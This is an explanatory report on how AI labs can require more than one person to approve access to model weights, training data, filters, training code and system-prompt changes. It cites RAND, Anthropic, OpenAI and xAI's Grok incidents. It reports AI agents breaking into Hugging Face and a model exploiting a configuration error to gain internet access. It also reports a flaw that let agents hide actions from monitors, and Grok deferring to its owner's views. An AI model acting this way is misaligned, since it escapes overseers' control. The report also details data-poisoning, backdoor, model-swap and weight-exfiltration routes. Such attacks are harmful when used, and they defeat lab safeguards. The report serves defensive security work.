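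In IANA's key ceremony, an administrator follows a written script while a witness records every departure from it. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* also requires two people to open the two safes, one holding the officers' credentials and the other the device. An outside auditor must attend, and members of the public may. IANA broadcast the February 2025 ceremony live and published the audit footage, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 56*.

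Labs can't copy this arrangement for everyday use of the weights. IANA usually needs the root key only four times a year, and each ceremony normally signs the working keys for three months. IANA can also sign them further ahead. Its *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists a ceremony in April 2020 that covered nine months, with the next in February 2021. A lab's customers use its weights every second, on thousands of machines, and the lab can't prepare the model's answers months ahead.

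The root key is 2,048 bits long, and the device that holds it does one job. A model's weights fill terabytes, many chips must hold parts of them at once, and researchers often want to change them. RAND proposed an equivalent sealed device for AI that could run and fine-tune a model but had no function for outputting its weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024, and it left open how a lab would copy the weights from one sealed device to another when the lab needed more capacity.

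The ceremony does suit a lab's rare actions, such as making a full copy for a new site or installing the master key that protects a store. A lab could also adopt IANA's use of outside officers, whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. IANA's officers repeat much the same script each time and can notice a change. A lab's officers would have a harder task, because they would have to judge whether each copy was needed.

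### Limiting how fast data can leave

An outbound bandwidth limit, or egress limit, caps how much data can leave the protected systems each second. It relies on a frontier model's weights being much larger than text and test results.

A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection capped at 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days. The cap gives a second person that long to notice an unauthorized transfer, though it does not stop the transfer itself.

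A thief may not need the full file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only four bits. A 2-terabyte model that uses 16 bits per weight would then shrink to 500 gigabytes, and even part of that might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. At 200 gigabytes, the transfer would take about 44 hours instead of 18 days, so a thief who started on Friday evening would finish on Sunday afternoon.

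RAND's own example limits are far stricter than 10 megabits a second. The table applies them to the same model.

| Limit on output | Full 2 terabytes | A useful 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 18 days | 44 hours |
| 50 researchers with 1 gigabyte a month each, all colluding (SL3 example) | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| 5 percent of the weights' size a year (SL4 example) | 20 years | 2 years |
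| 1 percent of the weights' size a year (SL3 example) | 100 years | 10 years |

The two SL3 examples differ by a factor of 30, which suggests the numbers are rough. RAND called for more research on where to set the limit. At SL3 the limit applies only to the flexible research interface, whereas at SL4 it covers all network connections combined. A combined limit matters because 100 servers that each stayed within 10 megabits a second could together send out the full 2 terabytes in about four and a half hours.

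The cap must be high enough to let legitimate traffic through. If a lab's public service produced a trillion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes of text per token, it would send out 4 terabytes daily, twice the size of the model. A cap of 10 megabits a second allows only about 108 gigabytes a day, so a tight cap is practical for training and research systems but not for the servers that answer the public, where an insider could try to disguise weights as ordinary answers. On those servers, the lab has to rely on the narrow interface and on software that flags unusual output, such as long stretches of unreadable text.

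This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits as well as headcount. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and said they would seriously harm legitimate use. Each group may be right about different systems within the same lab.

An administrator can switch off a bandwidth cap that exists only in software. RAND's SL4 list therefore recommends hardware limits, such as cables that cannot carry more than a set amount of data. It also recommends running software inside the store that constantly tries to send data out, so that the lab can find gaps before a thief does. A bandwidth cap can't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the list includes a ban on phones, laptops and memory sticks near the machines.

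### What the labs say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a tier of the company's own safety policy and differs from RAND's SL3.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The report describes the second approval as a practice borrowed from other security-conscious organizations. Anthropic also introduced limits on outbound bandwidth, which the report describes as more specific to protecting weights. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and did not quantify them. It hopes eventually to set them low enough that a thief could hardly finish copying the weights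 before the company noticed.

The ASL-3 standard leaves out the insiders who matter most for this control. It covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people with no standing or temporary access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access, can request temporary access, or work for a foreign state. An engineer entitled to use the two-party system is therefore outside the standard's scope. The second approval still hinders that engineer, but Anthropic presents it mainly as a defence against the takeover of a single account. RAND's SL3 does not exclude these insiders.

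The report also listed unfinished work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls." It did not say how many exceptions there were, so outsiders cannot judge how often the second approval applies. The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disputes that the company meets its own standard. Part of the argument concerns which insiders the standard covers, including whether it covers staff at the cloud companies that host the weights. Anthropic says that partners must have equivalent controls, including multi-factor login and protection against insiders.

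OpenAI's 2024 *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes an internal service called AccessManager that staff use to request access. A language model suggests the narrowest suitable role, people check the suggestion, and multi-party approval follows if the policy for that role requires it. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported that access to unreleased weights requires this approval.

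OpenAI's approvers, on this account, decide whether to grant someone a role, which the person can then use repeatedly until the grant ends. Anthropic's second person approves a request for access when it arises, which leaves less room for misuse later. OpenAI's network controls also differ from Anthropic's. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* summarized them as allowing traffic only to predefined destinations, which limits where data can go but does not slow it down. An insider could still send the weights to a private account at an approved destination, such as a cloud storage service, unless the rule distinguishes between accounts.

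OpenAI's later statements deal with other risks. OpenAI says that nobody will gain access in its projects with foreign governments without its direct approval, but one executive could be enough to give that approval. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it was raising security standards in the environments where it trains and tests models. SecurityWeek reported that workloads running untrusted or model-written code must now use stronger sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). These changes restrict what an AI system can reach and may make it harder for a model to copy its own weights, but they don't add a second human approver.

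The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels for its security recommendations. A level indicates which attackers the lab wants to stop, but not who can access the weights or who must approve that access. A separate RAND checklist recommends encryption, role-based access and a central inventory for model weights, but it lists neither a second approver nor a limit on output, so a lab could follow it in full and still let one engineer copy a model.

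Outsiders have confirmed little of this. Anthropic holds general security certifications that required audits, and it says outside auditors suggested important improvements to the early design of its ASL-3 controls. Neither shows that the second approval works today. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, placed the leading labs at roughly SL3 and noted that Anthropic enforced its bandwidth limits in the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. It based this assessment on public documents, including Anthropic's own risk report, not on an inspection.

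The same commentary described a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model. The reported breach involved use of the model, not theft of its weights, so it doesn't show that the two-party system failed. No outsider appears to have published a test of whether one employee at any of these companies could obtain a full copy of the weights alone.

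## Approving training runs, training data and training code

Limits on copying weights don't stop an insider from changing what a model learns, because that insider takes nothing out of the lab. Banerjee and Aarne put the average length of the 250 documents in Anthropic's backdoor experiments at 1,150 tokens, or about 287,000 tokens in total. That is roughly a megabyte of text, while someone stealing weights has to move hundreds of gigabytes past a bandwidth cap. Adding a megabyte to a dataset can look like a researcher's ordinary work.

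This insider would never send a request to the people who approve copies of the weights, so a lab needs separate approvals for what goes into training.

### One run from proposal to finished model

Suppose a lab plans to train a model with a trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens of text over 90 days. The training software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text, and the run takes 100,000 of these steps. The lab then trains the model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

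| Step | What an insider could do | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Start the run and set its computing budget | Train a model that colleagues don't know about, or keep training past the agreed end | Senior reviewers accept a written safety argument, and any of them can refuse |
| Add or change a dataset or a grader | Plant examples, or reward the wrong behaviour | Two or more people |
| Update a data filter | Let planted examples through | Two or more people |
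| Merge training code | Load unapproved data or skip a filter | A second engineer reads the change |
| Accept the final checkpoint | Hand over a different model | Several teams confirm where the file came from |

OpenAI proposed the approval arrangement for starting a training run. Code review is ordinary practice in software firms. The approvals for data, filters and finished models are based on Banerjee and Aarne.

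A training run's approval needs to be tied to the approvals of its code and data. Otherwise, two people could approve a dataset and the run could load a different file. A lab can prevent this by listing the hashes of the approved code, datasets and filters in the run's approval, and having the software that starts the run block anything that doesn't match.

An approval also needs to limit the computing budget. It can fix the number of chips, the number of steps and an end date, and the scheduling software can stop the job when it reaches any of them. Otherwise someone could use the rest of the budget to continue training on extra data after the reviewers had stopped watching. This check catches only large hidden runs, because fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original training and can fit within a research team's normal allowance.

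### Starting a run

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition, that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

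Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial site, described the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜. The training team writes the case for the run, covering alignment training (teaching the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. Another employee then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders review the exchange, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.

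With three reviewers, that means all three must approve a run before it starts, and any one of them can stop it. This gives the head of safety more power than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 did. Under that policy, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership may reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. It is unclear from the press coverage whether the chief executive could overrule a veto.

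The procedure mainly guards against model misbehavior and does less to prevent tampering by staff. The training team supplies most of the evidence, so an insider on that team could write an accurate case that omits data they had planted. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only RL training, not a lab's internal or public use of the model.

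OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes OpenAI had introduced. It also said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. The advisory group and the board's safety committee may examine these decisions, but OpenAI does not require their signatures.

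### Stopping a run

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best public evidence of who can stop training. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned RL run remained on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted in the newsletter thezvi).

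In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

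These pauses show that OpenAI's leaders can stop their own runs and will sometimes do so despite the drawbacks. There appears to be no public case of a reviewer stopping a run that the leaders wanted to continue, so the veto is untested.

OpenAI has also given lower-ranking staff a way to stop a run. Under the August rules, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges the alert in time, so a tired engineer doesn't have to decide at night to halt an expensive run. An insider on call could still acknowledge the alert and do nothing, so a second person should have to clear the alert.

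The alerts also depend on monitors that watch what models do, so they would not catch an employee editing a dataset. Even the monitoring of models has had gaps. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

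By December OpenAI was asking for rules that would bind its competitors too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They did not specify who would enforce this. Anthropic, which like OpenAI made its own decision to slow down, had delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to the same report, and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident.

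### Approving changes to data

Banerjee and Aarne want labs to require several people to authorize any change to a training dataset. They also want labs to keep the data on write-once storage, hold copies in distant places, and recompute the hashes periodically. These measures stop one person from quietly editing an approved dataset, but they don't help approvers judge whether it should be approved in the first place.

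No reviewer can read all the data for the example run. Its 100 trillion tokens come to about 75 trillion words, which would take one person 2.5 million years to read at 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year. Random sampling is unlikely to catch a small attack. If the average document has 1,150 tokens, the data contains about 87 billion documents, and a team that read a million of them at random would have about a 0.3 percent chance of seeing any of 250 planted ones.

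People can approve only the source of pre-training data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording each item's web address and date, every filter or transformation the lab applies, and the model that wrote any AI-generated text. They would treat data from outside suppliers with extra suspicion. An approver can check such a record in minutes and ask, for example, why a dataset that supposedly came from a public archive contains files that the archive doesn't have.

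Post-training data is small enough for people to read. One person could review 10,000 examples in about eight working weeks, at two minutes each. A lab gains most from careful human approval of this data because the main threat to it comes from insiders. OpenAI's September guidelines include review of RL datasets by both people and AI agents. Approvers should read the graders with equal care, because someone who edits a grader changes what the model learns without adding any data.

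Reading training data carefully does not reveal everything a model may learn from it. In work on subliminal learning, which Banerjee describes in an essay on AI integrity, a "teacher" model instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. A person reading the numbers would have found nothing to object to. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model, so an approver should ask which model produced the data and be most cautious when it is related to the model being trained.

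IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that OpenAI wants its training process to make it easy to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that staff can undo the effects.

### Why filters are not enough

Training datasets are too large for people to read in full, so labs screen them with automated filters. Banerjee and Aarne show why even a very good filter may fail. They assume that a backdoor needs 287,000 planted tokens and that a filter removes 99.9 percent of planted material. An attacker would then have to submit 287 million tokens, which is about three parts per million of a 100-trillion-token dataset.

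The calculation assumes that a small, fixed number of planted documents can backdoor a model of any size. The experiments tested only simple backdoors, in models with up to 13 billion weights, far smaller than the one in the example. The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes good text by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of the data, it would flag a trillion harmless tokens, about 3,500 for every planted one. Staff who checked the flagged text would find almost nothing wrong with it, and might loosen the filter to recover the lost data.

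More careful filtering doesn't fully solve the problem either. Banerjee and Aarne cite one experiment in which a language model used as the filter was given exact details of the attack but failed to remove the planted examples. In other research, a model learned both a trigger and a harmful behaviour from data that contained neither. Filters remain useful against crude attacks, but a lab shouldn't assume that data that has passed them is clean.

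Banerjee and Aarne worry that an insider could replace a filter with a less accurate one or corrupt its training examples. They propose that several people authorize every update and that different teams build different filters, such as one for spam and another for hidden messages, so that no single employee understands the whole system. They concede that dividing the work this way slows it down, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who still know everything.

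The division also makes approval harder. The second approver has to understand a filter to judge a change to it, and each additional person who understands it could design data to get past it. A lab could resolve this by drawing approvers from within each filter team and adding one outsider who sees only test results.

A lab can test its data filters by planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. If a filter that caught 98 percent of them last month catches 80 percent this month, someone may have weakened it. The person who writes the samples should not work on the filters and should change the samples often, because an insider who knew them could teach a weakened filter to recognize just those. The lab also has to keep the samples' hashes so it can remove any that slip through before training begins, or they would poison the model.

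### Reviewing training code

Many software companies already require a colleague to read and accept a programmer's code before it is added to the shared version. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework Google published in 2021, extends the idea to the finished program. The system that builds the program signs a record of the source code and the steps it used, so customers can detect whether someone altered the program later. The highest level of SLSA's first version also required two-person review of every change.

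A lab's training code, data-filtering code and run settings are text files, so people can review changes to them. The training system can sign a record of the code, datasets and settings that produced each checkpoint. Researchers often run experimental versions that no colleague has seen, so the review is binding only if the training machines reject unsigned code.

A finished model is harder to check than a finished program. Someone who doubts a program can often read its source and, if the developers have made the build reproducible, rebuild it and compare the hashes. A model's weights cannot be read like source code, and its behaviour comes mostly from its training data. Two honest reviewers could therefore approve every line of the training code while the dataset contained harmful instructions.

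Code review also assumes that two people understand each change, its author and its reviewer. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. If the engineer who assigned a task to the model didn't read the resulting code, the reviewer is the only person who has read it.

Human reviewers are having trouble keeping up with code written with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, followed a company with a mandate to double its output. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer was producing 1.8 times as many changes, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month. Changes took longer to finish, and the company kept pace by bypassing human reviewers, partly by replacing them with automated review.

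The same study found that the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, which suggests that quality did not decline. This is weak evidence of protection against insiders, because developers reverse a change when they notice that it has broken something, and a careful insider would avoid breaking anything visible.

Public AI research code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes each quarter on the code-sharing site GitHub. The share of changes that people reviewed was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others, and over time people left fewer comments per thousand lines on all changes. The researchers could identify AI-written code only where it left traces, so the true gap may be wider. Labs may also be stricter than open-source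 projects, which have no duty to review changes.

Other research gives a more mixed picture. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that many AI-written changes got no review at all. People may be reading some AI code more carefully while leaving much of the rest unreviewed. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), nearly all respondents had some experience of AI review, but the results did not support the idea that using it removes the difficulty of review volume.

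A lab that can't review everything properly can choose a small set of files for strict review. The obvious candidates are the code that loads data, the filters, the graders, the code that saves checkpoints and the approval settings. For these files, the lab can require approval from two people who have read the change and did not give the agent its task.

### What it costs to keep a record

If someone discovers tampering a year after a training run, investigators need to know what happened during the run. Banerjee and Aarne say a full record would include the weights before and after each step, the data in each batch and the settings, but they warn that keeping such a record would create major storage bottlenecks.

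A trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so saving the weights alone at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. At two US cents per gigabyte a month, close to the usual list price for cloud storage, keeping these snapshots would cost $4 million a month. The machines would also have to write 2 terabytes about every 78 seconds, the time each step takes, without slowing the training.

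Cheaper records are enough for most purposes. A lab that saved a checkpoint every six hours would have 360 checkpoints, which take up 720 terabytes and cost about $14,000 a month to store at the same price. The training text, at roughly four bytes a token, takes up 400 terabytes and costs about $8,000 a month. Storage cost is therefore no reason to discard the data. It is harder to make sure that nothing enters the run by another route.

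Hashes take up even less storage. A common type is 32 bytes whatever the size of the file, so hashes of all 100,000 snapshots need about 3 megabytes. The machines would still have to read the full 2 terabytes at each step to compute them. A protected list of these hashes would reveal if anyone later replaced an old checkpoint to hide what they had done.

The hashes can't prove that the weights came from honest training on the approved data. To test that, an auditor would have to rerun the training from one checkpoint with the recorded data and see whether it produced the next. Training is hard to repeat exactly because thousands of chips add up long lists of numbers and round each sum, so the total depends slightly on the order in which the chips finish. A rerun that differs in the last digit of one weight fails the hash comparison, just as a tampered model would.

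An auditor who has the checkpoints can measure how far the rerun has drifted from the original. Rerunning ten of the 360 six-hour intervals would take 60 hours on the full set of machines and have only a 2.8 percent chance of including a particular interval that someone had tampered with. The effect of a megabyte of planted text also might not stand out from ordinary rounding differences. Banerjee and Aarne recommend research into training methods that give the same result every time, which would make a hash comparison meaningful.

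### Accepting the finished model

An insider could train a harmful model separately and swap it for the real one at the end of the run. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap attack, and propose signing checkpoints and checking the signatures at each stage of development. They worry less about someone directly altering weights at random, because the model's error rate would be noticeably higher than the values saved during training. Banerjee adds that he wouldn't be surprised if labs in a hurry skipped that comparison.

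Banerjee guesses in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that the insider's easiest route is to make the harmful model better than its rivals at something and persuade colleagues to adopt it as the company's main model, which may not require breaking into anything. He therefore wants independent teams to sign off on each new main model, with a permanent record of the decision and regular outside audits. Approvers who see only impressive test scores have good reason to agree, so they should first confirm that the checkpoint's signed record leads back to an approved run. They should refuse a model with gaps in its history, however well it performs.

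The protection these approvals offer depends on which of them a lab has. In January 2026, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* set out three situations, called Plans A, B and C, to guide research on hidden loyalties.

| | Tests the finished model for hidden behaviour | Prevents swaps of widely used models | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
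|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

A Forethought note, labelled as rough research, guessed that frontier companies were at Plan C, but it gave no evidence from inside a lab. If the guess is right, better tests of the finished model would help little, since an attacker could pass them with a clean model and then swap in another. The note treats Plan C as purely a security problem, which suggests that a lab should secure the final checkpoint before it spends heavily on data controls.

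Under Plan B, testers would have to find a hidden behaviour without knowing what data the model was trained on. The author expects this to be insufficient in the end and would use it only while a lab builds the data record that Plan A needs. With such a record, Banerjee suggests, a lab could run all the training data through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. That would be expensive, and the lab might need to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for. This method would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the data.

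According to the Forethought paper, labs will more likely than not reach Plan A before such attacks could be catastrophic, because highly capable AI could speed up the engineering. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, the paper predicts Plan B instead.

OpenAI's later measures cover part of the gap. The September guidelines recommend write-once storage for transcripts of AI agents' actions, but a tamper-proof record of the datasets would be a separate task. In November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators access to checkpoints, source code and training data as each assessment requires. The evaluators can rely on that data only if it is the data the run used, which OpenAI could show by signing hashes of the datasets before training.

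## Approving changes to how a deployed model behaves

Even if a lab properly approves all its data and training code, staff can change how the model answers after release. A chatbot's replies depend on its weights, its system prompt and its filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. An insider can alter any of these without starting a training run, so the approvals for training don't apply.

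| Route | What the insider needs | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Permission to change a text file or a settings page | Within minutes |
| Switch off a safety filter | Permission to change one setting | Within minutes |
| Serve different weights | Another trained model and access to the servers | Within hours |
| Rewrite the rules for the model's behaviour | Authority over the document | At the next training run, or at once if a monitoring model applies the rules |

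The last route is to edit the document in which some labs describe how their models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Trainers and graders use such a document to decide which answers to reward, so adding a sentence to it can change later models without anyone editing the data directly.

### Why the prompt is the cheapest route

Someone who edits the prompt needs no chips or knowledge of machine learning and can try out the wording in a chat window beforehand, whereas an attacker who poisons training data has to wait for the run to finish and can't be sure what the model will learn.

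Ordinary code review may not cover a prompt edit. Companies often keep prompts in a database or on a settings page so that product staff can change them without waiting for engineers. Even when a prompt is stored with the code, a reviewer used to looking for programming errors may approve a grammatical English sentence without considering how it will change the model's answers.

Software also adds other text to the model's standing instructions, which may include search results and details about the user. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, noted in December 2024 that the prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot began with the user's name, handle and location. An attacker or an insider could use those details to aim instructions at particular people, for example to replace a German city with Seattle in answers to Americans. If the instructions targeted people elsewhere, a reviewer in California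 would see nothing odd unless the test accounts had other locations.

Banerjee and Aarne add that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. The reviewer might see only a strange string of characters or an ordinary-looking phrase, because the harmful behaviour would be in the model's weights. Reviewers should therefore reject any text whose purpose its author can't explain.

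### Two unauthorized changes at xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its chatbot Grok answers questions on his social network, X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt that affected answers about Musk. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a paper on AI systems that play down their creators' controversies, cites a headline in The Verge that Grok had "blocked results saying Musk and Trump 'spread misinformation'".

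In a post that Willison quoted, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them.

A required second signature would at least have made a colleague read the instruction. The colleague might still have approved it, because it favoured the company's owner and its author meant well. A signer from outside the team would have had firmer grounds for refusing if xAI had had a written rule against instructions that shield the company or its owner from criticism.

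In the next incident, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to people who had asked about other things. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced a statement in which xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and acknowledged that the change had circumvented its existing code review for prompts.

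xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. The second remedy addresses the failure most directly. If the servers had refused to load any prompt without two recorded approvals, a lone employee could not have skipped the review, unless that employee also controlled the servers.

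A one-hour delay before a change takes effect gives colleagues little chance to object if it starts at 3:15 a.m., so the delay should run only while a reviewer is on duty.

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had attributed both episodes to unauthorized changes. Outsiders can't check this for the May episode. xAI did not disclose who made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Musk had accused South African politicians of pushing for white genocide, so people wondered whether the employee acted alone. No public evidence shows that he asked for the change. A signed record of every prompt change, open to an outside auditor, could have settled the question.

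### The July 2025 failure

By early July, xAI was deliberately changing Grok's answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Another published instruction encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them.

At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed Grok's reply bot on X. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update had restored old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. They stayed live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

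xAI found the cause by running ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the bad answers persist. It blamed lines that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that had it match the tone and context of the post it was answering. In a hateful thread, Grok therefore produced more hate.

A second approval might not have prevented this incident even if xAI had enforced it, because the reviewer would have seen a code change that might not have included the old instructions. Approvers need to see the full text that the model will receive after the update.

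The episode also tested two of the remedies from May. xAI had put its prompts on GitHub, but the published versions lacked the lines it blamed. Willison concluded that the company was copying prompts there by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. The other remedy was round-the-clock monitoring. xAI said it noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, so the instructions had run overnight before the investigation began.

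The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, doubted that the prompt was the main cause. He argued that other companies' models don't turn into Nazis after a small edit to their instructions. If he is right, the approvers also needed evidence about the model itself. A prompt that is harmless with one set of weights may be dangerous with another, so a lab should repeat its prompt tests whenever it changes the weights.

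### A behaviour that nobody requested

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. When users asked it for opinions on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported the same habit with a question about colonizing Mars.

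Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt, which Grok would repeat on request. He guessed that the model had learned who owned xAI and treated the owner's opinion as a guide to its own. xAI later gave a similar explanation. When Willison reworded the question to ask whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and gave a long comparison. Another user who asked the original question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and give the opposite answer.

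No employee had proposed this behaviour, so a second person had no request to refuse. Only tests of the finished model could have caught it, and they would have had to repeat each question. If a model does something in one run out of five, asking once will miss it 80 percent of the time, and asking 20 times reduces that to about 1 percent.

xAI's remedy was a new line in the prompt saying that answers "must stem from your independent analysis". A later edit could remove that line, and the habit might return. A lab that fixes a problem this way should add the question that exposed it to the tests for every future change.

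*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model that consulted one individual's views as a reason to take secret loyalties seriously. The model is apparently Grok 4, which searched for Elon Musk's name. This habit was hardly secret, however, because Grok 4 displayed its reasoning and anyone could see the searches.

### Changes that the leadership wants

The New York Times examined xAI's deliberate edits. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, using xAI's system prompts from different dates. In May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent in the US since 2016. In June, after a user complained about Grok's answer on the subject, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July the prompt included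 an instruction to be politically incorrect, and Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers. xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" wording after the Hitler posts, then on 15 July restored an earlier prompt that allowed it.

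A second signer who worked for Musk could have stopped these edits only by defying him, so the chief executive's authority is again the problem. Publishing Grok's prompts did more, because it let the reporters recreate old versions of the model, although their tests would have missed any unpublished lines. But publication did not make xAI change course, since the company restored the disputed wording within days of a worldwide scandal.

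### One change from request to release

Banerjee and Aarne want multi-party approval before a release and independent verification that the model in service is the one the approvers authorized. The log would record who approved the release, what tests took place and how the lab intended the model to behave. A lab can apply the same controls to smaller changes.

Suppose a product team wants its chatbot to give shorter answers about health. The team writes a request that states the intended behaviour: health answers should stay under 150 words, the chatbot should still send people with chest pain to emergency services, and answers on other subjects should not change. Testers can check each of these requirements, but they could not test a request to make the chatbot "less preachy" in the same way.

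Software then assembles the old and new versions of the full prompt for several sample users in different countries and highlights every difference. It does the same for the filter settings. The request includes the hash of that exact text, just as the approval of a training run includes hashes of its code and data.

People outside the product team run both versions on a fixed set of questions, including questions on politics, competitors and the lab's own leaders. Asking each version 2,000 questions 20 times produces 80,000 answers in total. At 500 tokens an answer and the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4 in 2025, this would cost about $600. A lab can therefore afford to test even a one-line edit, though people still have to read the answers that changed most.

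The earlier sample approval table requires one signature from product staff and one from safety staff for a prompt edit. The product signer usually gains from a release, so the safety signer provides most of the independence. For changes that affect answers about politics or the lab itself, a third signature from someone outside both teams would help.

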